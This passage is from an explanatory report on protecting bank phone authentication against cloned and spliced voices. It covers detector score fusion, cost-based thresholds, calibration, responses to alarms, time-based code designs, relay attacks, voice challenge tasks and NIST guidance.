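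The first two checks do little to stop a good fake of a prompted code, because the fraudster knows the digits and a closer match to Anna's voice raises the speaker score. Suppose a clone always reads the right digits, passes speaker verification 90% of the time and passes the countermeasure 5% of the time. If the two results are independent, the clone gets through on 4.5% of attempts, compared with 90% without the countermeasure.

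The digit check should stay a separate yes-or-no decision. If the bank combined its result with the voice scores, a very convincing voice could make up for a wrong digit, which would defeat the purpose of a secret code. A wrong digit is also more often a mistake than fraud, so a new prompt is usually a better response than an alarm.

### Separate thresholds and fused scores

The bank can keep separate thresholds for the speaker and countermeasure scores or fuse the two scores into one.

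Separate thresholds are easy to understand, but one badly chosen threshold can ruin the result. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) used speaker verification as a gate and the countermeasure's score for the final decision. The EER for separating customers from other people was 0.74% with a strict gate and 44.45% with a lenient one. The lenient gate let strangers through, and the countermeasure correctly classified them as live speakers.

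The obvious way to fuse the scores is to add them, which works only if they are on comparable scales. In *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024) added the raw scores of a good speaker verification program and a good countermeasure. The EER for separating real customers from strangers and fakes combined was 20.46%, because the countermeasure's scores covered a much wider range and outweighed the speaker scores. Rescaling both sets of scores before adding them cut the EER to 2.73%.

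The rescaling turns each score into an approximate log-likelihood ratio, or LLR. For the countermeasure, this is

LLR = log [P(recording | genuine) / P(recording | fake)]

An LLR of 0 means the recording is equally probable whether the speech is genuine or fake. An LLR of 2.3 means the recording is ten times as probable if the speech is genuine as if it is fake, and −2.3 means the opposite. The speaker LLR compares Anna with other people in the same way.

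Even when the scores are LLRs, adding them lets strong evidence about the speaker cancel out evidence of a fake. Suppose a call has a 30% chance of being Anna live, a 65% chance of being a fake and a 5% chance of being a stranger. If all errors are equally bad, the bank should refuse the call. The additive rule accepts it because the square of the first probability (0.09) is greater than the product of the other two (0.03).

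The fusion study therefore proposes a different formula:

s = −log [(1 − ρ) e^(−LLR_speaker) + ρ e^(−LLR_genuine)]

Here ρ is the expected share of fakes among the callers whom the bank should refuse. For example, a clone might have a speaker LLR of 8 and a countermeasure LLR of −3. With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives −2.3 because the lower score dominates, whereas adding the scores gives 5, which looks safe.

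In the experiments, the new formula gave an EER of 1.43%, against 1.56% for the best additive version. That difference is well within the margin of error, so most of the measured gain came from rescaling. The formula is still safer for a bank, because addition works badly for a clone with a high speaker score and a low countermeasure score. Some ASVspoof 5 teams used simpler rules for the same purpose. One took the lower of the two scores, according to Wang and colleagues in the challenge's results paper.

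No fusion rule can make up for a countermeasure that doesn't work. An ASVspoof 5 baseline that fused AASIST with the organisers' speaker verification system had a minimum cost of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for speaker verification with random guesses in place of a countermeasure.

The same problem would arise with splices. If a countermeasure gives Anna's recorded digits a high score, both scores count towards accepting the call. A bank with a separate join detector could add its LLR to the formula as a third term, so that strong evidence of a join would be enough to reject the call. This extends the published formula, and nobody appears to have tested it on codes.

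The bank should store the separate scores, whichever rule it uses. A low speaker score and a low countermeasure score point to different kinds of fraud, and a fused score doesn't show which one caused the alarm.

### Putting a cost on each error

The EER treats a false rejection and a false acceptance as equally important. ASVspoof 5 replaced it as the main measure for countermeasures with a detection cost function:

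DCF = β × P_miss + P_fa

β = C_miss (1 − π) / (C_fa π)

P_miss and P_fa are the false rejection and false acceptance rates, C_miss and C_fa are the costs of one false rejection and one false acceptance, and π is the expected share of fakes among all calls. A system that accepts everything has a DCF of 1, so a countermeasure with a higher DCF is worse than having none.

The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and weighted accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine speaker, according to Wang and colleagues' first report on the challenge. That gives β = 0.95 / (10 × 0.05) = 1.90.

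For a system that checks both the speaker and the speech, Shim and colleagues' a-DCF adds a third error:

a-DCF = C_miss π_tar P_miss + C_fa,non π_non P_fa,non + C_fa,spf π_spf P_fa,spf

The three terms cover refused customers ("tar", for target), accepted strangers ("non", for non-target) and accepted fakes ("spf", for spoof). Each is weighted by the cost of that error and by how common that kind of caller is.

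ASVspoof 5 assumed 94.05% customers, 0.95% other people and 5% fakes, with both kinds of false acceptance costing ten times as much as a false rejection. Dividing by the cost of accepting everyone gives

a-DCF = 1.58 P_miss + 0.16 P_fa,non + 0.84 P_fa,spf

The three shares are assumptions about where the system will be used, not counts from the test recordings. Shim and colleagues advise against calculating a single EER for strangers and fakes together, because it changes with how many of each are in the test. Neither cost function covers the speech recogniser, so a bank has to separately count the callers it refuses because their digits were misheard.

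### How the threshold moves

If the scores are accurate LLRs, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is −log β. With the challenge's β of 1.90, the threshold is −0.64, so the bank should raise an alarm when a recording is at least 1.9 times as probable if fake as if genuine.

Fakes probably make up far less than 5% of a bank's calls. No published count gives the true rate for spoken codes, so we assume 20 fakes in 100,000 calls. With the same costs, β = 0.9998 / (10 × 0.0002), or about 500, and the threshold falls to −6.2. The bank should then raise an alarm only if the recording is at least 500 times as probable if it is fake as if it is genuine.

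The table shows how this affects a hypothetical detector with an EER of 3%, accurate LLRs and bell-shaped score distributions. Each row uses the best threshold for its assumptions, but all the results are for the same 100,000 calls, 20 of them fake.

| Assumed share of fakes | Cost of accepting a fake, relative to a false rejection | β | Threshold | Genuine callers flagged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
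| 5% | 10 | 1.9 | −0.64 | 2,010 | 19.1 |
| 0.02% | 10 | 500 | −6.2 | 21 | 11.8 |
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 5 | −1.6 | 1,050 | 18.5 |
| 0.02% | 10,000 | 0.5 | +0.69 | 4,490 | 19.6 |

With the costs in the second row, the bank does best by letting eight of the 20 fakes through, because those costs make a successful fraud only ten times as bad as a false rejection. If an alarm only sends a confirmation request to Anna's phone, a false rejection does very little harm, and a ratio of 1,000 or more may be realistic. The bank therefore has to decide what an alarm will do before it chooses a threshold.

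### Alarms in 100,000 calls

At the equal-error threshold, the bank doesn't adjust for how rare fakes are. The table assumes 99,980 genuine calls and 20 fakes. The last two rows use error rates from tests described earlier.

| Detector | Genuine callers flagged | Fakes caught | Share of alarms that are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for both errors | 9,998 | 18 | 1 in 556 |
| 3% for both errors | 2,999 | 19.4 | 1 in 156 |
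| Microsoft's test on real calls, clones fed in directly | 1,000 | 17.6 | 1 in 58 |
| ARCAS 290M on ASVspoof 5 | 158 | 20 | 1 in 9 |

Going from 10% to 3% catches only one or two more fakes but spares about 7,000 genuine callers a false alarm. The ARCAS row is very optimistic for a bank, because the ASVspoof recordings are longer than a spoken code and contain no splices.

With β = 500, the 3% detector has a DCF of about 15, so by that measure it does 15 times as much harm as having no detector. At the same β, a detector that catches 90% of fakes would be worth using only if it flagged fewer than 0.18% of genuine callers.

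*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a similar example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of legitimate interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3% when 0.1% are attacks and 0.9% when 0.01% are. The defence ranks attacks above legitimate interactions equally well in all three cases, so a vendor's accuracy figures would not reveal the difference.

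They suggest checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 callers ask to pay someone new, and 15 of the 20 fakes are among them. The 3% detector would then flag about 150 genuine callers and catch 14 or 15 fakes, so about one alarm in 11 would be a fake. The other five fakes would go unchecked, which is acceptable only if those callers can't do much damage.

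### Calibration

Setting the threshold at −log β works only if the scores behave like LLRs. Calibration adjusts the scores so that a threshold fixed in advance gives the intended balance of errors. Two teams in the open condition of ASVspoof 5 show how much calibration matters.

| | T45 | T27 |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 2.59% | 3.42% |
| Cost at the best threshold, chosen afterwards | 0.075 | 0.094 |
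| Cost at the preset threshold of −0.64 | 1.000 | 0.138 |

T45 separated genuine speech from fakes better than any other entry, but its scores all lay between 0 and 1. The preset threshold was −0.64, so the system accepted every fake. T27 had used logistic regression to convert its scores to log-likelihood ratios (LLRs), and its detection cost at the preset threshold was close to the lowest it could have achieved with any threshold.

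T45's scores looked like probabilities, and a simple transformation largely fixed the problem:

LLR ≈ log [y / (1 − y)]

A score y of 0.9 becomes 2.2 and a score of 0.1 becomes −2.2. The order of the recordings stays the same, so the EER doesn't change, but the preset threshold now falls among the scores and can separate them. T45 was not unusual, since 14 of the 34 entries in the open condition had a cost of 1.000 at the preset threshold, including three of the top four. The organisers encouraged teams to submit LLRs but did not consider this in the ranking, so many teams had little reason to do it.

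Logistic regression is more general because it doesn't require the original scores to look like probabilities. It uses labelled genuine and fake recordings to fit a straight line, LLR = a × score + b. Martín-Doñas and colleagues used it on one of their ASVspoof 5 detectors and cut the cost at the preset threshold from 0.56 to 0.07, while the EER stayed at 1.23%. Another calibration method raised the cost for a second detector from 0.07 to 0.14, so a bank should check the calibration on recordings it did not use for fitting.

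Calibration can also fail when the calls change. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept a detector's threshold fixed when moving from ASVspoof 2019 to In-the-Wild. Its EER rose from 0.21% to 11.2%, but at the fixed threshold it rejected 78.7% of genuine speech and accepted only 0.3% of fakes. Most of the genuine recordings scored below the threshold, even though the detector could still rank many of them above the fakes.

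One method for correcting the threshold without labels treats the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then places the threshold between them. This lowered false rejections on In-the-Wild to 47.3%. On a collection that was 96% fake, the same method accepted everything, because both quarters consisted mostly of fakes.

If a bank received 20 fakes in 100,000 calls, the lowest-scoring quarter of calls would include at least 24,980 genuine ones. Any threshold above that quarter would flag all of them.

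Because almost all of a bank's calls are genuine, it can also use a much simpler method that needs no labelled fakes. It takes a month of scores and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of calls fall below it. This gives about 100 alarms per 100,000 calls and limits false rejections to about 0.1%. The bank still needs a test with fakes to find out how many the threshold will catch. It should also check the alarm rate for each phone network and type of device, because the detector can often reject one group of customers even when the overall rate is low.

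Calibration can't make a detector better at ranking splices below genuine calls. If a spliced code and a live code get the same score, they will still get the same score after calibration.

### Repeated attempts

A fraudster who fails can try again. If a clone has a 4.5% chance of passing and each attempt is independent, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is

1 − 0.955³ ≈ 12.9%

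Real attempts are not independent. The fraudster probably uses the same clone, phone and room each time, so a clone that fails once is likely to fail again. In the extreme case, 4.5% of clones always pass and the rest never do, so extra attempts don't help the fraudster.

A fraudster who learns from each failure could do better than 12.9%. He could switch to another voice generator, or keep asking for new prompts until one uses only digits he has recorded. The bank should therefore avoid telling a caller which check failed, and should count failed attempts across calls as well as within one call.

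A limit on attempts per customer doesn't stop a fraudster who moves on to other customers. If each attempt has a 4.5% chance of passing, a fraudster who makes one independent attempt on each of 100 accounts has a 99% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.955^100). The bank could look for clusters of failures that share a phone number, a device or the same recorded digits.

Retries also help genuine callers, but some will keep failing because their voice or phone causes the low score. If a detector instead rejected 3% of genuine calls at random, only about 3 in 100,000 callers would fail three times in a row. Callers who keep failing need another way to prove who they are.

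### What to do after an alarm

The bank can refuse a flagged call, hand it to staff or ask for another check. The 3% detector flags 2,999 genuine callers and 19.4 fakes.

Refusing every flagged call stops all 19 fakes but also turns away about 3,000 customers. That might be tolerable if they could visit a branch, but not if the code check is their only way to block a stolen card.

People are poor at judging recordings by ear, so handing the calls to staff may not be safer. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments in an online listening game. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes and only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, while a detector was right 94.5% of the time. People were about as good at recognising fakes as in a similar 2021 study, but more suspicious of real speech.

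If bank staff did equally well on the flagged calls by listening alone, they would wrongly refuse about 1,080 genuine callers and let five or six of the 19 fakes through. Checking the calls would take about 250 hours at five minutes each. Müller and Choong suggest sending people only the recordings that a detector is unsure about, since people and detectors make different mistakes. That would reduce the workload, but those recordings would probably be harder to judge than the ones in the game.

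Staff can help more by asking questions. Ho and colleagues cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which the intended victim stopped by asking a question that depended on shared knowledge. A bank employee can do the same, as long as a fraudster couldn't have collected the answer in a fake survey call.

The best response to an uncertain score is usually an extra check. The table compares the three responses, assuming that 95% of genuine callers and no fraudsters can complete the extra check.

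| Response to an alarm | Genuine callers turned away | Fakes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | 2,999 | 19.4 |
| Staff decide by listening | 1,077 | 13.8 |
| Require another check | 150 | 19.4 |

The assumption about fraudsters is optimistic, since some will also have stolen the customer's phone or password. Even so, an extra check makes false alarms much less harmful, so the bank can set a higher threshold and catch more fakes. Ho and colleagues similarly note that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

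The bank could ask for another check after a moderately low score and refuse the transaction after a very low one, while still letting the customer freeze the account. In either case, it has to act before the money moves, because a correct alarm that reaches the fraud team an hour later won't stop the transfer.

None of these responses helps with a fake that raises no alarm. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that detectors alone are insufficient for account recovery and other high-risk actions. For those actions, the bank should require the second check from every caller, whatever the score.

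## Designing a code check that survives a missed fake

Sooner or later a detector will accept a fake, and the damage depends on what else the fraudster needs. With a prompted code, the bank gives him the digits. If the digits come from an app on Anna's phone, he still has to get them, and the easiest way is often to persuade Anna to read them out.

### What still protects the account

The table covers cases where speaker verification and the countermeasure have both accepted the fake voice. "Relay" means the fraudster tricks Anna into giving him a valid code or approving his request, then uses the code or approval with the bank straight away.

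| Design | Replay | Splice | Clone | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted digits | Works only with a recording of that exact code | Works | Works | Unnecessary, because the bank supplies the digits |
| Secret code from an app | Fails once the code expires | Fails without the current digits | Fails without the current digits | Works |
| Code split between both parties | Fails once the code expires | Fails without the current digits | Fails without the current digits | Works if he can talk to both parties at once |
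| Call back to a known number | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works if Anna confirms his request |
| Confirmation in a logged-in app | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works if Anna approves his request |

In every row except the first, a better fake voice alone gains the fraudster almost nothing. The hypothetical clone that passes both voice checks on 4.5% of attempts would get through about once in 22 million attempts if it also had to guess a six-digit secret code. With no countermeasure, it would still get through only about once in 1.1 million, so the detector's quality hardly matters until the code leaks.

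Repeated guessing is still unlikely to succeed. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government services, allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts before the code generator has to be disabled, which gives an attacker about a 0.01% chance of guessing a six-digit code.

### A code that two people share

Some families have adopted the banks' solution to the same problem. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes how Ben Guarino, an editor at the magazine, and his brother linked their authenticator apps to the same QR code, so their phones show the same six digits at the same time. Either brother can start the check by asking for the number. The other reads out the first three digits, and the one who asked then reads out the last three.

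The phones don't need to contact each other. Each app stores the same secret K and calculates

code = f(K, ⌊t / 30⌋) mod 1,000,000

where t is the time in seconds and f is a function that nobody can practically run backwards to find K. With this common setting, the code changes every 30 seconds.

Suppose the code is 407173. The brother who has to prove himself says "four, zero, seven", and the other replies "one, seven, three". A fraudster with a perfect clone of either voice would still have to guess three digits, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The exchange also lets each brother check the other, whereas a customer who reads a whole code to a bank doesn't find out whether it really is the bank.

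Splitting the code makes each three-digit half much easier to guess. Ten tries succeed about 1% of the time and 100 tries about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). This is fine between brothers, since two wrong answers would end the conversation. But a fraudster who makes one guess on each of 1,000 bank accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one right. NIST requires at least six digits for codes of this kind, so a bank that wants a two-way check should have each side read its own six digits.

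The scheme fails if someone steals the secret, K. The QR code contains K, so anyone who photographs it or copies it from a backup can calculate both halves of every future code. Neither brother would notice, and their only remaining protection would be the sound of the voice. They would have to delete the old secret and set up a new one. A bank has the same problem on a larger scale because, as NIST points out, the verifier holds the same keys as its customers' code generators. A thief who copied the bank's keys could produce codes for every customer.

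Tricking one brother into reading his digits does less damage, because they soon expire. If a fraudster calls and asks for the code, the brother reads the first three digits, "four, zero, seven", and the fraudster has to answer with the last three, which he doesn't know. But if he is also on the phone to the other brother, he can pass the first three along. The second brother accepts them and reads out the last three, which the fraudster repeats to the first brother. Both brothers have done the check correctly and believe it succeeded.

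A fixed rule about who speaks first would make this harder. If the caller always reads the first half, a fraudster who rings both brothers has to speak first on both calls and has nothing to pass on. He could still message one of them and ask him to call back on a false number. The case for the rule rests on reasoning about the exchange, and nobody appears to have tested whether people would stick to it when a frightened relative seems to be on the line.

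Most of the magazine's staff who described their arrangements use a code word instead. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at Berkeley, has one with his wife and advises couples to quiz each other occasionally, because people forget words they rarely use. A code word needs no phone, which matters when the caller claims to have lost theirs. But a fraudster who hears it once can use it until the family changes it. As soon as one editor proposed a question, a relative gave away the answer in a group text.

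### When Anna reads the code to the wrong person

A fraudster who calls Anna and claims to be from her bank's security team may be able to get a code without stealing anything. NIST says that codes a person types or copies by hand are not phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to a particular session. An impostor can pass it to the real bank and log in. By NIST's definition, a phishing-resistant method has to protect customers even if they aren't paying attention.

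Expiry times help against old recordings. Under the NIST rules, a code based on a clock has to change at least every two minutes, a code sent to a phone is valid for at most ten, and the bank may accept each code only once. A recording of Anna reading Monday's code won't work on Tuesday. These limits don't stop a relay, which takes a few seconds.

Reading the code aloud also lets a fraudster record the current digits in Anna's real voice, so one mistake by Anna can defeat both checks. Suppose 2% of customers who receive a fake bank call give the caller a code. A bank that assumes the fraudster then needs a voice clone, which has a 4.5% chance of passing, would expect nine successful frauds per 10,000 calls. If recordings of real customers pass the voice checks half the time, there would be 100.

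The bank could have customers enter the code on the keypad, so that a recording of the call doesn't contain the spoken digits. This helps only a little, because a fraudster can still clone Anna's voice from a recording of the rest of the conversation.

Cryptographic login removes the code. Anna's phone or security key holds a private key and signs a message that includes the web address of the site she is using or details of the connection. If she is on a fake site, those details don't match the real bank's, so the bank rejects the signature. An ordinary phone call has no web address to check, so this protection doesn't extend to calls by itself. Anna could instead log in to the bank's app with such a key and start the call from there. Before anyone spoke, the bank would know which customer had logged in, so she wouldn't need to read out a code.

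### Calling back and confirming in an app

When a bank hangs up and rings the number on file, the call goes to Anna's phone instead of to whoever made the request, so a fraudster who never receives the call can't use a fake voice on it. The same precaution works for individuals. The man in Kolkata who was fooled by an acquaintance's cloned voice rang the real person only after he had paid. Seth advises people to stop the conversation and call back on a number already saved in their phone.

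The direction of the call matters. A fraudster can make an incoming call display almost any number, so seeing Anna's number on the caller ID is poor evidence that the call comes from her phone. *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (ASU News, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers sent people simulated scam calls. Some of those who entered digits from their Social Security numbers later said that the company name on the caller ID had helped convince them.

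A call back fails if the fraudster has taken over the number, for example by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card. NIST tells organisations to check for a recent SIM change, number transfer or new device before they send a code over the phone network. A call back also fails if the bank lets a fraudster change the number on the account and then rings the new one. NIST treats a change of phone number as a new login method that needs its own security checks.

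The bank's wording on the second call also matters. "Did you ask us to send £4,000 to a new account?" gives Anna a chance to say no. A recorded message that asks her to read out a code gives her much less information, and a fraudster can tell her to expect the call.

Confirmation in an app has a similar weakness. NIST no longer accepts a simple "approve" button, because attackers have sent people repeated requests until they approved one to make the requests stop. Anna instead has to enter a code from one channel into the other. On a phone call, the bank could read her a number to type into the app. Letting her choose the number from a short list isn't enough, because she could guess.

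This stops a fraudster who only sends requests and hopes Anna approves one, but not one who is on the phone with both her and the bank, since he can repeat the number to her. The app should therefore show exactly what she is approving, including the amount and the recipient. Even then, he may convince her that approving the payment will cancel it. Among the designs that use an ordinary phone call, an app with clear transaction details probably allows the least fraud, but it still depends on Anna reading the screen.

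### Tasks that are hard for a live clone

The bank can also make the voice harder to fake by using a challenge-response check. It asks the caller to do something at short notice that people find easy and voice generators do badly, such as whispering a sentence. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed this for phone calls. The response has to sound natural, match the claimed speaker, perform the requested task and arrive in time.

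The most detailed experiment on voices is *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), which collected 18,600 genuine recordings of 100 people performing up to 20 tasks. The researchers then used a voice converter called FreeVC to turn everyone else's recordings into each person's voice, producing 1.6 million fakes. This resembles a fraudster who performs the task himself while software changes his voice.

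They scored each recording by how badly it had come out:

M = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if a classifier recognises the task and 0 if it doesn't, W is the share of word information lost, and R is a predicted quality rating out of 5. A fake whisper scores 0.57 if it no longer sounds whispered, loses 30% of its word information and has a quality rating of 3. A genuine whisper scores 0.08 if it loses 5% of its word information and has a quality rating of 4.

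The table gives the AUC for some of the tasks, which measures how well this score separates fakes from genuine recordings.

| Task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech, no task | 56% |
| Speak over instrumental music | 98% |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 97% |
| Say foreign words | 97% |
| Whisper | 92% |
| Speak in a high pitch | 86% |
| Sound happy or sad | 82% |
| Read quickly | 67% |
| Hold the nose | 63% |
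| Imitate another accent | 57% |
| Clap while speaking | 51% |

The ten best tasks averaged 88.7%, while the score on ordinary speech was little better than guessing. Conventional detectors did better on ordinary speech, and RawNet2 reached 86.0% in the same study.

On a balanced set of difficult recordings, human judges were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the software's automatic score. In a second test, judges who could see the software's result were right 79.4% of the time. Using the software's result whenever the judge was unsure raised this to 84.5%, still below the software alone. A bank might keep a person involved to explain decisions to customers, but these results don't show that doing so would catch more fakes.

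Some of the best tasks may work badly on a real call. The converter failed on the music task largely because the fake no longer contained recognisable music. Noise suppression on a mobile phone could also remove the music from Anna's genuine call, making it seem that she hadn't done the task. The participants recorded themselves through a website, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. Genuine speakers also fail some tasks. Human judges accepted about 86% of their attempts overall, but only 43% of their attempts at nose-holding.

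Asking Anna to whisper the code would make splicing harder, because a fraudster is unlikely to have recordings of her whispering digits. But a whisper has no pitch, and her enrolment recordings are in her normal voice, so speaker verification would probably be less accurate. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

The larger concern is that the tasks go out of date quickly. FreeVC made six of the nine tasks from *Deepfake CAPTCHA* ineffective only a year after that paper proposed them. Mittal and colleagues left out text-to-speech systems because they reproduced emotion and rhythm poorly at the time. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), these systems increasingly support laughter, sighing and whispering.

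No published experiment seems to have tested voice challenges against generators from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent test, *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), used faces. In 108 live video sessions with six people and two face-swapping programs, some gestures gave little or no benefit. The 2024 voice figures are therefore best read as results for the generators of that time. A bank that wanted to use a challenge would have to test it against current cloning tools, and keep testing it.

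### How well people recognise a clone

If the software misses a fake, a person is often the last one who could catch it. Bank staff usually don't know the customer's voice, so studies of strangers' voices are the most relevant to them.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. The median listener said "same person" for 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, and for 11% of the pairs of two people who sounded alike. A separate group of 300 listeners judged single recordings and identified 60.8% of the clones as fake and 67.4% of the real voices as real.

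Listeners did worse with shorter recordings and with scripted speech. A spoken code is both short and scripted, so a bank employee who heard only six digits would probably do worse than these averages.

Other results vary widely. The review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports accuracy between 60% and 80% in many studies. In the online game run by Müller and Choong, people recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), 22 people listened to simulated scam calls and were right only 37.5% of the time. That is worse than guessing, but the test used just two human speakers and two stock AI voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices.

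A short training course is unlikely to make call-centre staff a reliable check against fake speech. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who saw the correct answer after every round, were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. Most people had stopped playing by round 50, so part of the gain could come from better players staying longer. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain activity but not their accuracy.

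The evidence on whether relatives would do better with cloned voices is thin and not encouraging, even though *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026) reports that familiarity with a voice helps people identify who is speaking. The review of earlier studies cites an experiment in which people who knew a university professor correctly identified a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time.

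The context of a call can matter more than how the voice sounds. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person in each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice from a familiar number. The voice and number together were highly persuasive, and the participants saw no immediate defence except an agreed code word.

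*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports a much larger survey, in which 4,100 American adults judged recordings or transcripts of scam calls. When the caller was a cloned "sister in distress", 36.1% said they would or might comply with the request. That figure includes people who were unsure, and presumably nobody heard a clone of their own sister, so it is a poor estimate of how many would really pay. How persuasive the caller seemed was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not the listener thought the voice was AI. Listeners recognized real human voices less than half the time, so someone who has learned to be suspicious of voices may reject a genuine call for help. A code or a call back would settle whether the call was genuine.

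### Official guidance and what banks do

The fourth revision of NIST's authentication rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025), permits face and fingerprint checks under conditions but states that "biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". In NIST documents, capitals mark a strict requirement.

The conditions for other biometrics give some idea of how far voice would have to improve. A system may wrongly match at most 1 in 10,000 strangers and should reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. It can be used only with a physical device, and users must have a non-biometric alternative. At its equal-error threshold, Maghsoodi and colleagues' random-digit system wrongly accepted about 150 in 10,000 male strangers, even without any attempts to fake a voice.

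The ban covers using a voice to establish who somebody is. On a plain reading, it doesn't stop an organisation from running a countermeasure on its calls and treating a low score as a warning. It also doesn't forbid a customer from reading out a code from an app, though NIST wouldn't count that as phishing-resistant. NIST restricts codes sent over the phone network. An organisation that uses them must assess the risk, tell customers about it, offer at least one unrestricted alternative and plan for when NIST no longer accepts them.

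These rules are written for US government services, and private banks can choose whether to follow them. They also have some influence outside government through certification. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has issued new criteria based on the 2025 version. It is less clear what financial regulators expect of voice checks, so a bank should ask its regulator before relying on a voice check for payments.

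There also seems to be no reliable public count of the banks that kept or withdrew voice checks in 2025 and 2026. Customer surveys are easier to find. SC Media UK's *British banking customers express concerns over AI deepfake security* reports that 53% of respondents to a November 2026 survey thought texted codes were no longer enough. The survey came from Digidentity, which sells identity checks, and it records opinions about security rather than measuring it.

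### Keeping voice as one signal

Analysing the voice is still reasonable, provided that callers with a good score must also pass the other check. If they could skip it, a fraudster with a clean recording of Anna would have the easiest route into her account.

Voice analysis is most useful when a code has leaked without a recording. If Anna typed her code into a fake website, the fraudster has the digits but may have no sample of her voice. He would need to find one, clone her voice and get the clone past the countermeasure before the code expired. At the hypothetical 4.5% pass rate, four or five of every 100 such codes would lead to a successful fraud. The benefit is much smaller if she read the code aloud to him.

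Even a small extra cost could discourage some attackers. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* estimates that automated scam calls earn only $1 to $3 an hour with the three voice systems that make any profit. If fraudsters needed a separate clone for every victim, the calls might no longer be worthwhile. The extra cost is less of a deterrent when a bank account has a large balance, because one success could pay for thousands of failures.

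Voice checks are also convenient, since software can analyse the conversation without any extra steps for the customer. In the Digidentity survey, 62% of people said they would accept at most two extra minutes of security checks. A call back or an app confirmation could take up much of that time, so a bank might ask for one on every large payment, but on a balance enquiry only if the voice score is low.

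A bank that replaced its phone checks with a face scan could make blind or low-vision customers less secure. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind or low-vision Americans about identity checks for government services. Participants often found it difficult or impossible to take selfies, photograph documents or complete on-screen liveness tests alone, and some had to share private information with a helper.

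The US Social Security Administration faced this problem in 2025, when it stopped verifying identity by phone for many services and sent people online or to a local office. After protests from disability groups and lawmakers, it exempted applications for disability benefits, Supplemental Security Income and Medicare from the office visit. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. The dispute concerned phone access in general, so it doesn't show that voice recognition is secure. A bank can serve customers by phone without identifying them by voice, for instance by calling them back or accepting a code from a device that reads it aloud.
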